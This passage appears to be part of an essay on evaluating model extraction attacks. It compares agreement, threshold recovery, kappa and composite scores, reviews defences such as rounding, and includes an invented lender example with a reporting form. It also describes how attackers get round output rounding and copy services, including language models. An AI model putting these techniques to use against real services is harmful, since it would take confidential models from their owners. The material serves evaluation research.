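Suppose two surrogates each agree with their targets on 90% of test images. One attacker had the target's training images, architecture and full output scores, while the other had only the target's labels for generated images. The second attack is a much greater threat to a company that keeps its data private, but the agreement score doesn't reflect this. An attacker may also start with a network that someone else has already trained on similar images, and some of the agreement would then exist without any queries to the target.

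Readers often have to work out these conditions for themselves. Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of them from the experiments, because only a small share of the papers they reviewed stated their assumptions about the attacker, and some of those ran experiments that did not follow the stated assumptions. Foerster and colleagues found similar problems in comparisons of attacks that recover network weights, so exact recovery has them too.

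### Uniform inputs, query curves and a named kind of success

Oksuz and colleagues' 2026 review contains advice that would have prevented several of these problems. They prefer uniform inputs for claims of functional recovery. An evaluator who follows this preference should draw values for the fields that the service accepts. For example, researchers often encode an occupation with five possible values as five columns of zeros and ones. If they drew each column independently, only 5 of the 32 combinations would describe a person with exactly one occupation.

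For attacks that train a surrogate, they recommend a curve of agreement against queries and the number of queries each attack needs to reach the same agreement. MEGEX, an attack that uses gradient explanations, shows why both are useful. An older attack needed 20 million queries to train an image classifier with 81.13% accuracy. MEGEX reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million queries, an eighth as many, and reached 91.61% with 20 million, a gain of about 10.5 percentage points. Both comparisons use task accuracy, so they don't measure how well the surrogate agrees with its target.

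Without a curve of score against number of queries, readers can miss that an attack which saves many queries also produces a worse copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that their attack on support vector machines needs 5 to 224 times fewer queries than an older one, "with comparable test accuracy". On the mushroom data, it used 1,001 queries to the older attack's 11,301, but scored 94.5% to the older attack's 98.5%. If the score is agreement, the new attack's copy disagreed with its target nearly four times as often. Adult was the only one of the four datasets on which the new attack both used fewer queries and scored higher.

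Oksuz and colleagues list explanation alignment, along with label agreement and parameter recovery, among the kinds of success that researchers should name. Explanations align when the target and surrogate give similar ones, for example by highlighting the same parts of an image. Some attacks train the surrogate to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its labels. A surrogate could match the explanations well and still have a different architecture and weights.

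Their last recommendation concerns the cause of an attack's success. To find out how much explanations help, the evaluator should run the same attack with and without them and keep everything else fixed:

$$\Delta = M(\text{with explanations}) - M(\text{without explanations})$$

Here $M$ is the chosen measure, such as agreement after 1,000 queries. Magara and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Autolycus across six datasets and five types of target. Using the explanations to choose which features to change gave no systematic advantage over choosing features at random. LIME's interval edges raised agreement by up to 41 percentage points on continuous features, but attackers who calculated similar edges from their own data gained about as much. The explanations mostly helped the attacker choose where to query and revealed little about the target itself.

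### Defences judged by one measure

A defence can spoil parameter recovery while agreement stays high, so whether it appears to work can depend on the measure used. Rounding is the simplest example. Suppose a lender's approval probability is a logistic function of income in thousands, with a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 30,000, and that each 1,000 band of income near the threshold contains 0.5% of applicants. An attacker queries incomes of 29,000 and 34,000 and solves the two resulting equations for the weight and threshold.

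| Probabilities returned | Recovered weight | Recovered threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.500 | 30,000 | 100% |
| Two decimal places | 0.496 | 29,986 | 99.99% |
| One decimal place | 0.521 | 29,779 | 99.89% |

With whole-number incomes, neither rounded version gives exact recovery, although agreement hardly changes. The attacker can also adapt to the rounding by searching for the incomes at which the reported probability changes. With one decimal place, it changes from 0.4 to 0.5 where the true probability is 0.45, and from 0.5 to 0.6 where it is 0.55. Binary search finds each of these two incomes with 17 queries, and together they give the weight and threshold almost exactly. This takes 34 queries, compared with 2 without rounding.

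Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regressions. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. They plotted disagreement on test records and found similar results on uniform inputs. These results show that rounding does little to prevent someone from copying the service's behaviour, but they don't show how far rounding moved the recovered weights, which someone protecting a confidential formula would want to know.

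On decision trees, rounding can worsen the results on both measures, because the path-finding attack has fewer distinct values for telling leaves apart. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but on two trees this happened only when the service rounded to two places. Rounding the confidence scores had no effect on trees that predict a number, because each leaf's prediction already identified the leaf.

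Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead judged defences of linear classifiers by the geometric error of the recovered weights. One defence randomly returns wrong labels. For a classifier with 64 features, flipping 40% of the labels raised the number of queries needed for a geometric error of at most 0.0001 from 900 to 36,546. At Amazon's prices, the attack would still have cost $3.65.

A subtler defence draws a new linear model for each query from a collection of similar, accurate models. It defeated the most efficient attacks because they query points close to the boundary, where the answers were wrong about half the time. A simpler attack queries points in random directions. It adds up the points with one label, subtracts those with the other and takes the direction of the result as its estimate of the weights. It reached a geometric error of about 0.1 with at most 10,000 queries, but needed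 about 10 million to reach 0.001.

For inputs spread evenly in all directions, a geometric error of 0.1 corresponds to about 97% agreement. So the defence may be strong enough for an owner who wants to keep the precise weights secret, but an attacker who only wants a usable copy can get one after 10,000 queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that geometric error is often not directly correlated with how well a model predicts.

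Later work on defences has mostly measured agreement or accuracy. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz and colleagues added random noise to the interval edges in LIME's explanations. The surrogates became more accurate and agreed more closely with the target, apparently because the noise led the attacker to query more varied inputs. This is a good reason to reject noise as a defence against this attack, but it doesn't show whether noise would stop an attack that needs exact explanations. The Tree Reconstruction Attack, for example, might fail if the service added noise to its counterfactuals.

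Magara and colleagues evaluated a service that withholds LIME's interval edges. Their own attack calculates edges from the attacker's data. For targets with continuous features, its agreement was 16.3 percentage points higher than that of Autolycus without LIME's edges and 7.0 points higher than that of Autolycus with them. Withholding the edges therefore lowered Autolycus's agreement by about 9.3 points, and an evaluator who tested only Autolycus might have mistaken that drop for real protection. The edges are not the target's thresholds, so there was also no reason to expect that withholding them would keep those thresholds secret.

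A defence applied only to explanations also cannot protect a model better than removing the explanations would. Oksuz and colleagues built privacy noise into counterfactuals, which lowered agreement towards the level an attacker reaches without counterfactuals. The evaluator should report that level too, because it may already be high enough for the attacker's purpose.

### Copies of language models

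For language models, benchmark scores and human preference are the usual substitutes for agreement. Equal benchmark scores mean equal task accuracy, which is weak evidence that one model copies the other.

In a preference test, raters see an answer from the target and one from the surrogate and choose the better one. A surrogate should win about half the time whether it repeats the target's answers word for word or always gives different but equally good ones. A surrogate that wins more often than that has better answers in the raters' view, which makes it a less faithful copy. The win rate does not measure how closely the surrogate's weights match the target's.

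*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* measures the similarity of responses, which is closer to agreement. The score still needs reference points, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. The evaluator could compare the target with itself to find a realistic upper limit, and with an unrelated model of similar ability to find a baseline. If the surrogate scores no higher than the unrelated model, the score provides no evidence of copying. Oliynyk and colleagues consider work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it.

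### When one number is enough

Researchers who compare dozens of attacks need a way to rank them, and a table with ten columns may leave readers unable to choose. A single score is sound if all the attacks have the same goal, the score measures how well they achieve that goal, and they are tested with the same targets, test inputs, service outputs and query budgets.

Magara and colleagues' comparison, which gave the competing attacks the same starting inputs, comes close to this. Average agreement is a reasonable way to rank those attacks for someone who wants to copy a classifier's behaviour on similar data with a similar number of queries.

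Agreement cannot rank attacks that all achieve exact recovery, because they all score 100%. The number of queries is then the natural score, provided that the service returns the same information to each attack. Path-finding, which uses confidence scores, and the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which uses counterfactuals, both aim to copy a tree's behaviour exactly. Comparing their query counts helps an attacker choose between them only if the attacker can get both kinds of output.

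One number can also rank attacks with different goals if the reader has a single purpose. A company worried about competitors offering a copy of its service could rank exact and trained copies together by agreement on its customers' inputs. The same ranking would be wrong for a lender worried about applicants learning its income threshold. A weighted average of agreement and recovery doesn't solve this, because the company and the lender would need different weights.

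## A worked report on two extraction attacks

The lender in this example, its applicants, both attacks and all their results are invented. The lender refers a loan application to a human reviewer if any of three rules applies, and passes it otherwise:

- The size rule applies if the amount is more than 10,000.
- The new-account rule applies if the account is under 30 days old and the amount is more than 2,000.
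- The frequency rule applies if the applicant has made more than 5 applications in a day.

These rules contain four thresholds, and all three features take only whole numbers. The lender hires an evaluator to test two attacks and lets the evaluator see the rules. The evaluator sets aside 20,000 past applications that neither attacker has used. The lender's rules refer 600 of them.

The first attacker builds surrogate A by sending 500 typical applications, receiving only labels, training a small decision tree on the results and rounding the tree's thresholds. The second attacker, who builds surrogate B, also receives explanations. Each explanation gives the values at which the decision would change, but not which decision applies at exactly those values. The attacker finds all four thresholds with 24 explanation requests, then uses three more queries to learn which decision applies exactly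 at three of them. The attacker skips this check for the size rule and assumes that the lender refers an amount of exactly 10,000.

| Rule | Lender refers if | Surrogate A refers if | Surrogate B refers if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Amount over 10,000 | Amount over 10,600 | Amount of 10,000 or more |
| New account | Under 30 days and over 2,000 | Under 45 days and over 2,000 | Under 30 days and over 2,000 |
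| Frequency | More than 5 in a day | Missing | More than 5 in a day |

### From disagreements to scores

Surrogate A fails to refer 40 applications for amounts from 10,001 to 10,600, all from accounts at least 45 days old. It also fails to refer another 20 that the lender refers for frequency, and it wrongly refers 30 applications from accounts between 30 and 44 days old. Some of its errors cancel out. If someone with a 35-day-old account asks for 10,300, the lender refers the application under the size rule and surrogate A refers it under its faulty new-account rule, so the labels match.

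Surrogate B makes only one kind of mistake, but it makes it 300 times, because many applicants ask for exactly 10,000.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Both refer | 540 | 600 |
| Only the lender refers | 60 | 0 |
| Only the surrogate refers | 30 | 300 |
| Neither refers | 19,370 | 19,100 |

Agreement is the share of applications in the first and last rows:

$$\text{A: } \frac{540+19{,}370}{20{,}000}=99.55\% \qquad \text{B: } \frac{600+19{,}100}{20{,}000}=98.50\%$$

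A surrogate that refers nobody agrees with the lender on the 19,400 applications that the lender passes, or 97.0% of the total. The 95% Wilson intervals for agreement are 99.45% to 99.63% for A and 98.32% to 98.66% for B, so random variation in which applications were tested does not explain the difference.

*Recall*, the share of the lender's referrals that the surrogate also refers, is 540/600 (90.0%) for A and 600/600 (100%) for B. *Precision*, the share of the surrogate's referrals that the lender also refers, is 540/570 (94.7%) for A and 600/900 (66.7%) for B.

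Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for how common each label is, needs the expected agreement $p_e$. The lender refers 3% of applications, A refers 2.85% and B refers 4.5%:

$$p_e^A = 0.03\times0.0285+0.97\times0.9715=0.9432$$

$$p_e^B = 0.03\times0.045+0.97\times0.955=0.9277$$

$$\kappa_A=\frac{0.9955-0.9432}{1-0.9432}=0.92 \qquad \kappa_B=\frac{0.9850-0.9277}{1-0.9277}=0.79$$

Surrogate A therefore does better on agreement, precision and kappa, and surrogate B on recall.

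Uniform inputs reverse the order. Suppose the evaluator draws amounts from 1 to 20,000, account ages from 0 to 999 days and 1 to 10 applications in a day, each independently. Because the evaluator knows all the rules, the expected agreement follows from the sizes of the regions where the labels differ. For A the three regions are the amounts just above 10,000, the frequent applicants and the accounts of 30 to 44 days:

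$$0.03\times0.955 \;+\; 0.5\times(0.1+0.4\times0.955) \;+\; 0.015\times0.4\times0.5 = 0.273$$

Agreement is 72.7%. A surrogate that refers everyone would score 75.6%, because most of these invented applications break at least one rule. Surrogate B errs only when the amount is exactly 10,000, the account is at least 30 days old and there are at most 5 applications:

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}\times0.97\times0.5\approx0.00002$$

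That is an agreement of about 99.998%.

The evaluator set a recovery tolerance of zero steps before the attacks. Surrogate A recovers 1 of 4 thresholds. It has the 2,000 threshold right, but its size threshold is off by 600, its account-age threshold is off by 15 days, and it has no frequency threshold. It recovers no complete rules, because a complete rule needs every threshold, direction and inequality to be right. Surrogate B recovers all 4 thresholds and 2 of the 3 rules completely.

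The evaluator counted B's mistake as a wrong inequality. Counting it as a one-step threshold error instead would give B a threshold score of 3 out of 4. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator has to state it in the report.

### What a weighted average does to the ranking

Suppose someone wants a single score and averages agreement with the share of thresholds recovered, giving agreement a weight of $w$:

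$$S_A = 0.9955\,w+0.25\,(1-w) \qquad S_B = 0.9850\,w+1.00\,(1-w)$$

Surrogate A ranks first when $S_A > S_B$, which means

$$0.0105\,w>0.75\,(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w>\frac{0.75}{0.7605}\approx0.986$$

With equal weights on agreement and exact recovery, B scores 0.993 and A scores 0.623. B still leads, by 0.987 to 0.921, when agreement gets 90% of the weight. When agreement gets 99%, A leads by 0.988 to 0.985.

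It would be a mistake to conclude that B is the better copy for nearly any reader. The number 0.986 is so high because the two agreement scores differ by about one percentage point while the recovery scores differ by 75. Agreement has little room to vary when a surrogate that refers nobody already gets 97%. Rescaling it changes the result, even though both surrogates stay the same:

| Scale for agreement | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | A ranks first if the weight on agreement exceeds |
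|---|---|---|---|
| Share of matching labels | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.921 | 0.793 | 0.854 |
| 0 for referring nobody, 1 for full agreement | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| 0 for the worse surrogate, 1 for the better | 1 | 0 | 0.429 |

With equal weights, A ranks first on the last scale. Anyone who prefers one of the surrogates could choose a reasonable-looking scale that ranks it first.

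Statisticians who build country indices know this problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that composite scores "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions". It recommends testing how the result depends on the scale, weights and aggregation method, and keeping the score easy to break down into its parts. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) uses 47 alternative rankings to give each country's rank a confidence interval. For two surrogates, the equivalent is to report the weight at which their order changes.

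An unweighted mean of agreement, kappa, recall, precision and threshold recovery is still a choice of weights, because it would put four fifths of the weight on matching labels. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use tools for financial tasks, averages nine metrics. A language model judges six of them, so its judgments carry 67% of the weight. *FinTrace* also ranked its 13 models again with each metric dropped in turn, and the largest change corresponded to one swapped pair out of 78. The lender's two-part score is less stable. With equal weights, dropping threshold recovery moves A ahead of B.

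Other composite rankings are also stable. *StoreBench* (2026) has AI agents run a simulated online shop and scores them on business results, reliability and continuity. Doubling the weight on reliability, with the extra weight taken from business results, left the top four of seven models in place and swapped only the fifth and sixth. The published scores imply that the top three models have the same order on business results as on reliability, so moving weight between the two can't reorder them.

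*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares six attacks that train a smaller language model on a larger one's answers, each with 1,000 queries. SODA had the highest average task accuracy, 61.12%, and scored 0.338 on similarity to the target's responses. QEDKS had the highest similarity, 0.349, with an accuracy of 59.10%. In a weighted average of the two measures, SODA ranks first if accuracy has a weight above about 0.35, and QEDKS ranks first if the weight is lower. A third attack, Model Leeching, nearly matched SODA's accuracy but had a similarity of only 0.073. It keeps only the parsed answers from the target's responses, which is enough to learn the tasks but not the style. The benchmark reports the measures separately and gives no overall ranking.

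### Choosing between the surrogates

Surrogate A is normally the better choice for predicting the lender's decisions on ordinary applications, because it makes 90 mistakes and surrogate B makes 300. An auditor forecasting how many reviewers the lender needs would also do better with A. The true number of referrals is 600, and A predicts 570 while B predicts 900.

A rival lender that wants to copy the referral service has to consider what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed referral costs $c$ times as much as an unnecessary review, A's mistakes cost as much as $60c+30$ unnecessary reviews and B's cost as much as 300. The two are equal at $c=4.5$. A missed fraud could easily cost more than 4.5 reviews, in which case B is the better choice despite its lower agreement.

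Surrogate B is safer for an applicant who wants to avoid a review, because it never passes an application that the lender refers. The lender refers only 60 of the 19,430 test applications that A passes, but the applicant would be relying on A exactly where it is wrong. Anyone who asked for 10,600 because A passes that amount would be referred every time.

B is also much better for learning the confidential rules. A competitor who used A would never find out that the lender counts applications per day. An auditor could rely on B for the new-account and frequency rules, but would wrongly report that the lender reviews everyone who asks for exactly 10,000.

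B would be easy to repair. One query for exactly 10,000, from an old account with a single application that day, would reveal the wrong inequality, and correcting it would make B functionally equivalent to the target. Repairing A would require finding a missing rule and moving two thresholds. The agreement rates, 98.50% and 99.55%, do not measure this difference in repair effort.

### A form for the report

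A fixed form makes omissions easier to notice because they leave a blank line. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording AI evaluations in a common format, says that readers of AI evaluations can't reliably identify what a report omits or trace an overall claim to its evidence. Extraction research has the same problem. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 29 do not state whether the surrogate started from pretrained weights.

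The form has nine lines:

1. Claim: the kind of success, in terms of agreement, recovery or equivalence.
2. Access: everything the attacker knew, held and received, including data, model type, pre-trained models, labels, scores and explanations.
3. Query budget: the number of queries, including any used for validation, and the agreement at other budgets.
4. Input distributions: where the test inputs came from, and the range of any uniform inputs.
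5. Agreement: counts, interval and baselines, with separate figures for each label.
6. Recovery: each threshold and rule, with the tolerance.
7. Certificate: what someone has proved, over which region, or "none".
8. Repeated runs: how many, how much they varied, and how the evaluator chose the run in the report.
9. Not tested: anything a reader might otherwise assume.

The evaluator should fill in the claim, the distributions, the tolerance and the number of runs before the attack. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends committing to such choices in advance so that researchers can't choose what to report after they know the results. For example, someone who had seen the results could allow threshold errors of up to 10%, which would count A's 10,600 as correct and raise its recovery score from 1 of 4 to 2 of 4.

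*Rigor in AI* also recommends breaking results down, since totals can hide where a system fails. For the lender, that means reporting the 60 missed referrals as 40 from the size rule and 20 from the frequency rule. A reader can then see that one rule is slightly misplaced and the other is absent.

Oksuz and colleagues give ten reporting recommendations, most of which fit into these lines. The claim and access lines cover their advice to name the asset at risk and the attack's exact output, to separate knowledge of the model from what the service returns, and to say how well the attacker's data match the target's. The third line includes the results they request at several budgets. More queries do not always help an attack. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, raising the budget to 10,000 queries sharply reduced the similarity scores of two of the four attacks tested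 at different budgets.

One of their items is whether the person sending the queries, the person whose data an explanation concerns and the attacker are the same. This matters most for attacks on personal data, but an extraction attacker could also collect explanations that the lender sent to other applicants. If that happened, the access line should record it.

The comparison they recommend, between extraction with and without explanations, is simple for surrogate B. B's attacker used 27 queries with explanations. Binary search with labels alone would take 44: 15 for each of the two amounts, 10 for the account age and 4 for the number of applications. Assuming an attacker with labels alone had suitable starting applications and knew that the new-account rule combines two conditions, the explanations saved 17 queries. They also led to B's only mistake, which a binary search over whole numbers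 would have avoided by showing that 10,000 passes.

Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend testing an attack with each of its parts removed, publishing code and negative results, and testing the attack against defences designed for the same situation. Results from removing parts belong with the budget results, missing defence tests belong on the last line, and code needs only a link. Their guidelines concern attacks that copy behaviour, and neither list includes the recovery of individual thresholds, a certificate or the spread over repeated runs. Those lines come from work on attacks that recover rules. Khouna and colleagues, for example, certify their copies and average every experiment over five random seeds.

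The certificate line needs the most care, because an evaluator can sometimes prove more than the attacker can. Neither attacker here can prove anything. An attacker could certify a copy of this target with the Tree Reconstruction Attack if the explanation service completely searched any box the attacker chose. The target has two thresholds on the amount and one on each other feature, which make at most $3\times2\times2=12$ boxes, so the attack would need at most 23 queries. Khouna and colleagues compare such counts with the number of queries an attacker would need to confirm an answer it already knew, which they put at $2n+1$ for $n$ thresholds, or 9 here.

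The evaluator has both sets of rules, so they can compare them box by box without any queries. For surrogate B, this comparison proves that the labels match on every possible application except those for exactly 10,000 from accounts at least 30 days old with at most 5 applications in a day.

### The completed form

| Line | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | High agreement on natural inputs; no claim of recovery | Recovery of all thresholds and two of three rules; no claim of equivalence |
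| Access | Labels; 500 typical past applications; names of the three features; no pre-trained model | Labels and explanations giving the values at which decisions change; names of the three features; no past applications |
| Query budget | 500, none for validation. Average agreement over ten runs: 98.1% at 100 queries, 99.3% at 500, 99.6% at 2,000 | 27, of which 24 used explanations. Binary search with labels alone: 44, given suitable starting applications |
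| Input distributions | 20,000 past applications, no overlap with queries; uniform over amounts 1–20,000, ages 0–999 days, 1–10 applications | Same |
| Agreement, natural inputs | 19,910 of 20,000, or 99.55% (99.45% to 99.63%); referring nobody: 97.0%; kappa 0.92; recall 90.0%; precision 94.7% | 19,700 of 20,000, or 98.50% (98.32% to 98.66%); referring nobody: 97.0%; kappa 0.79; recall 100%; precision 66.7% |
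| Agreement, uniform inputs | 72.7%, calculated from the rules; referring everyone: 75.6% | 99.998%, calculated from the rules; referring everyone: 75.6% |
| Recovery, tolerance of zero steps | 1 of 4 thresholds (2,000); errors of 600 and 15 days; frequency threshold missing; 0 of 3 complete rules | 4 of 4 thresholds; size rule has the wrong inequality; 2 of 3 complete rules |
| Certificate | None from the attack; the evaluator's comparison disproves equivalence | None from the attack; the evaluator's comparison proves equal labels except in the stated case at exactly 10,000 |
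| Repeated runs | Ten, each with a fresh sample; agreement 98.9% to 99.6% at 500 queries; 2,000 threshold right in four runs, no other threshold in any; report uses the first run | Five, from different starting applications; same four thresholds and same wrong inequality each time |
| Not tested | Whether referrals are justified; defences; later applicants | Whether referrals are justified; defences; later applicants; services with less precise explanations |

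A's one correct threshold appeared in only four of the ten runs, and A's attacker rounds amounts to the nearest hundred, so the exact match was probably partly luck. The missing frequency rule is easier to explain, because the 20 applications that A misses because it lacks this rule are only one in a thousand, and a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none like them.

The entry "whether referrals are justified" means nobody measured task accuracy. The evaluator knows which applications the lender refers but not which were fraudulent, so the evaluator can't report whether either surrogate would make a good fraud filter.

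The summary sentence for surrogate A could be:

> The attack used 500 queries that returned only labels. Its surrogate made the same referral decision as the lender on 99.55% of 20,000 held-out applications (95% interval 99.45% to 99.63%), compared with 97.0% for a surrogate that refers nobody. The attack recovered only one of the four thresholds and none of the three rules in full.

For surrogate B:

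With 27 queries, 24 of them using explanations, the attack recovered all four thresholds and two of the three rules in full. However, the surrogate wrongly refers some applications for exactly 10,000, which reduces its agreement on 20,000 held-out applications to 98.50% (95% interval 98.32% to 98.66%). A model that referred nobody would score 97.0%.

Shorter versions can easily be inaccurate. "The attack extracted the lender's rules with 99.55% fidelity" is false for surrogate A, which has none of the rules in full. "The attack exactly recovered the lender's model" is false for surrogate B because of one inequality, and "98.5% equivalent" has no clear meaning, since two models are either equivalent or not. In a few words, an accurate summary is "99.55% agreement on past applications" for A and "all four thresholds, two of three rules" for B.
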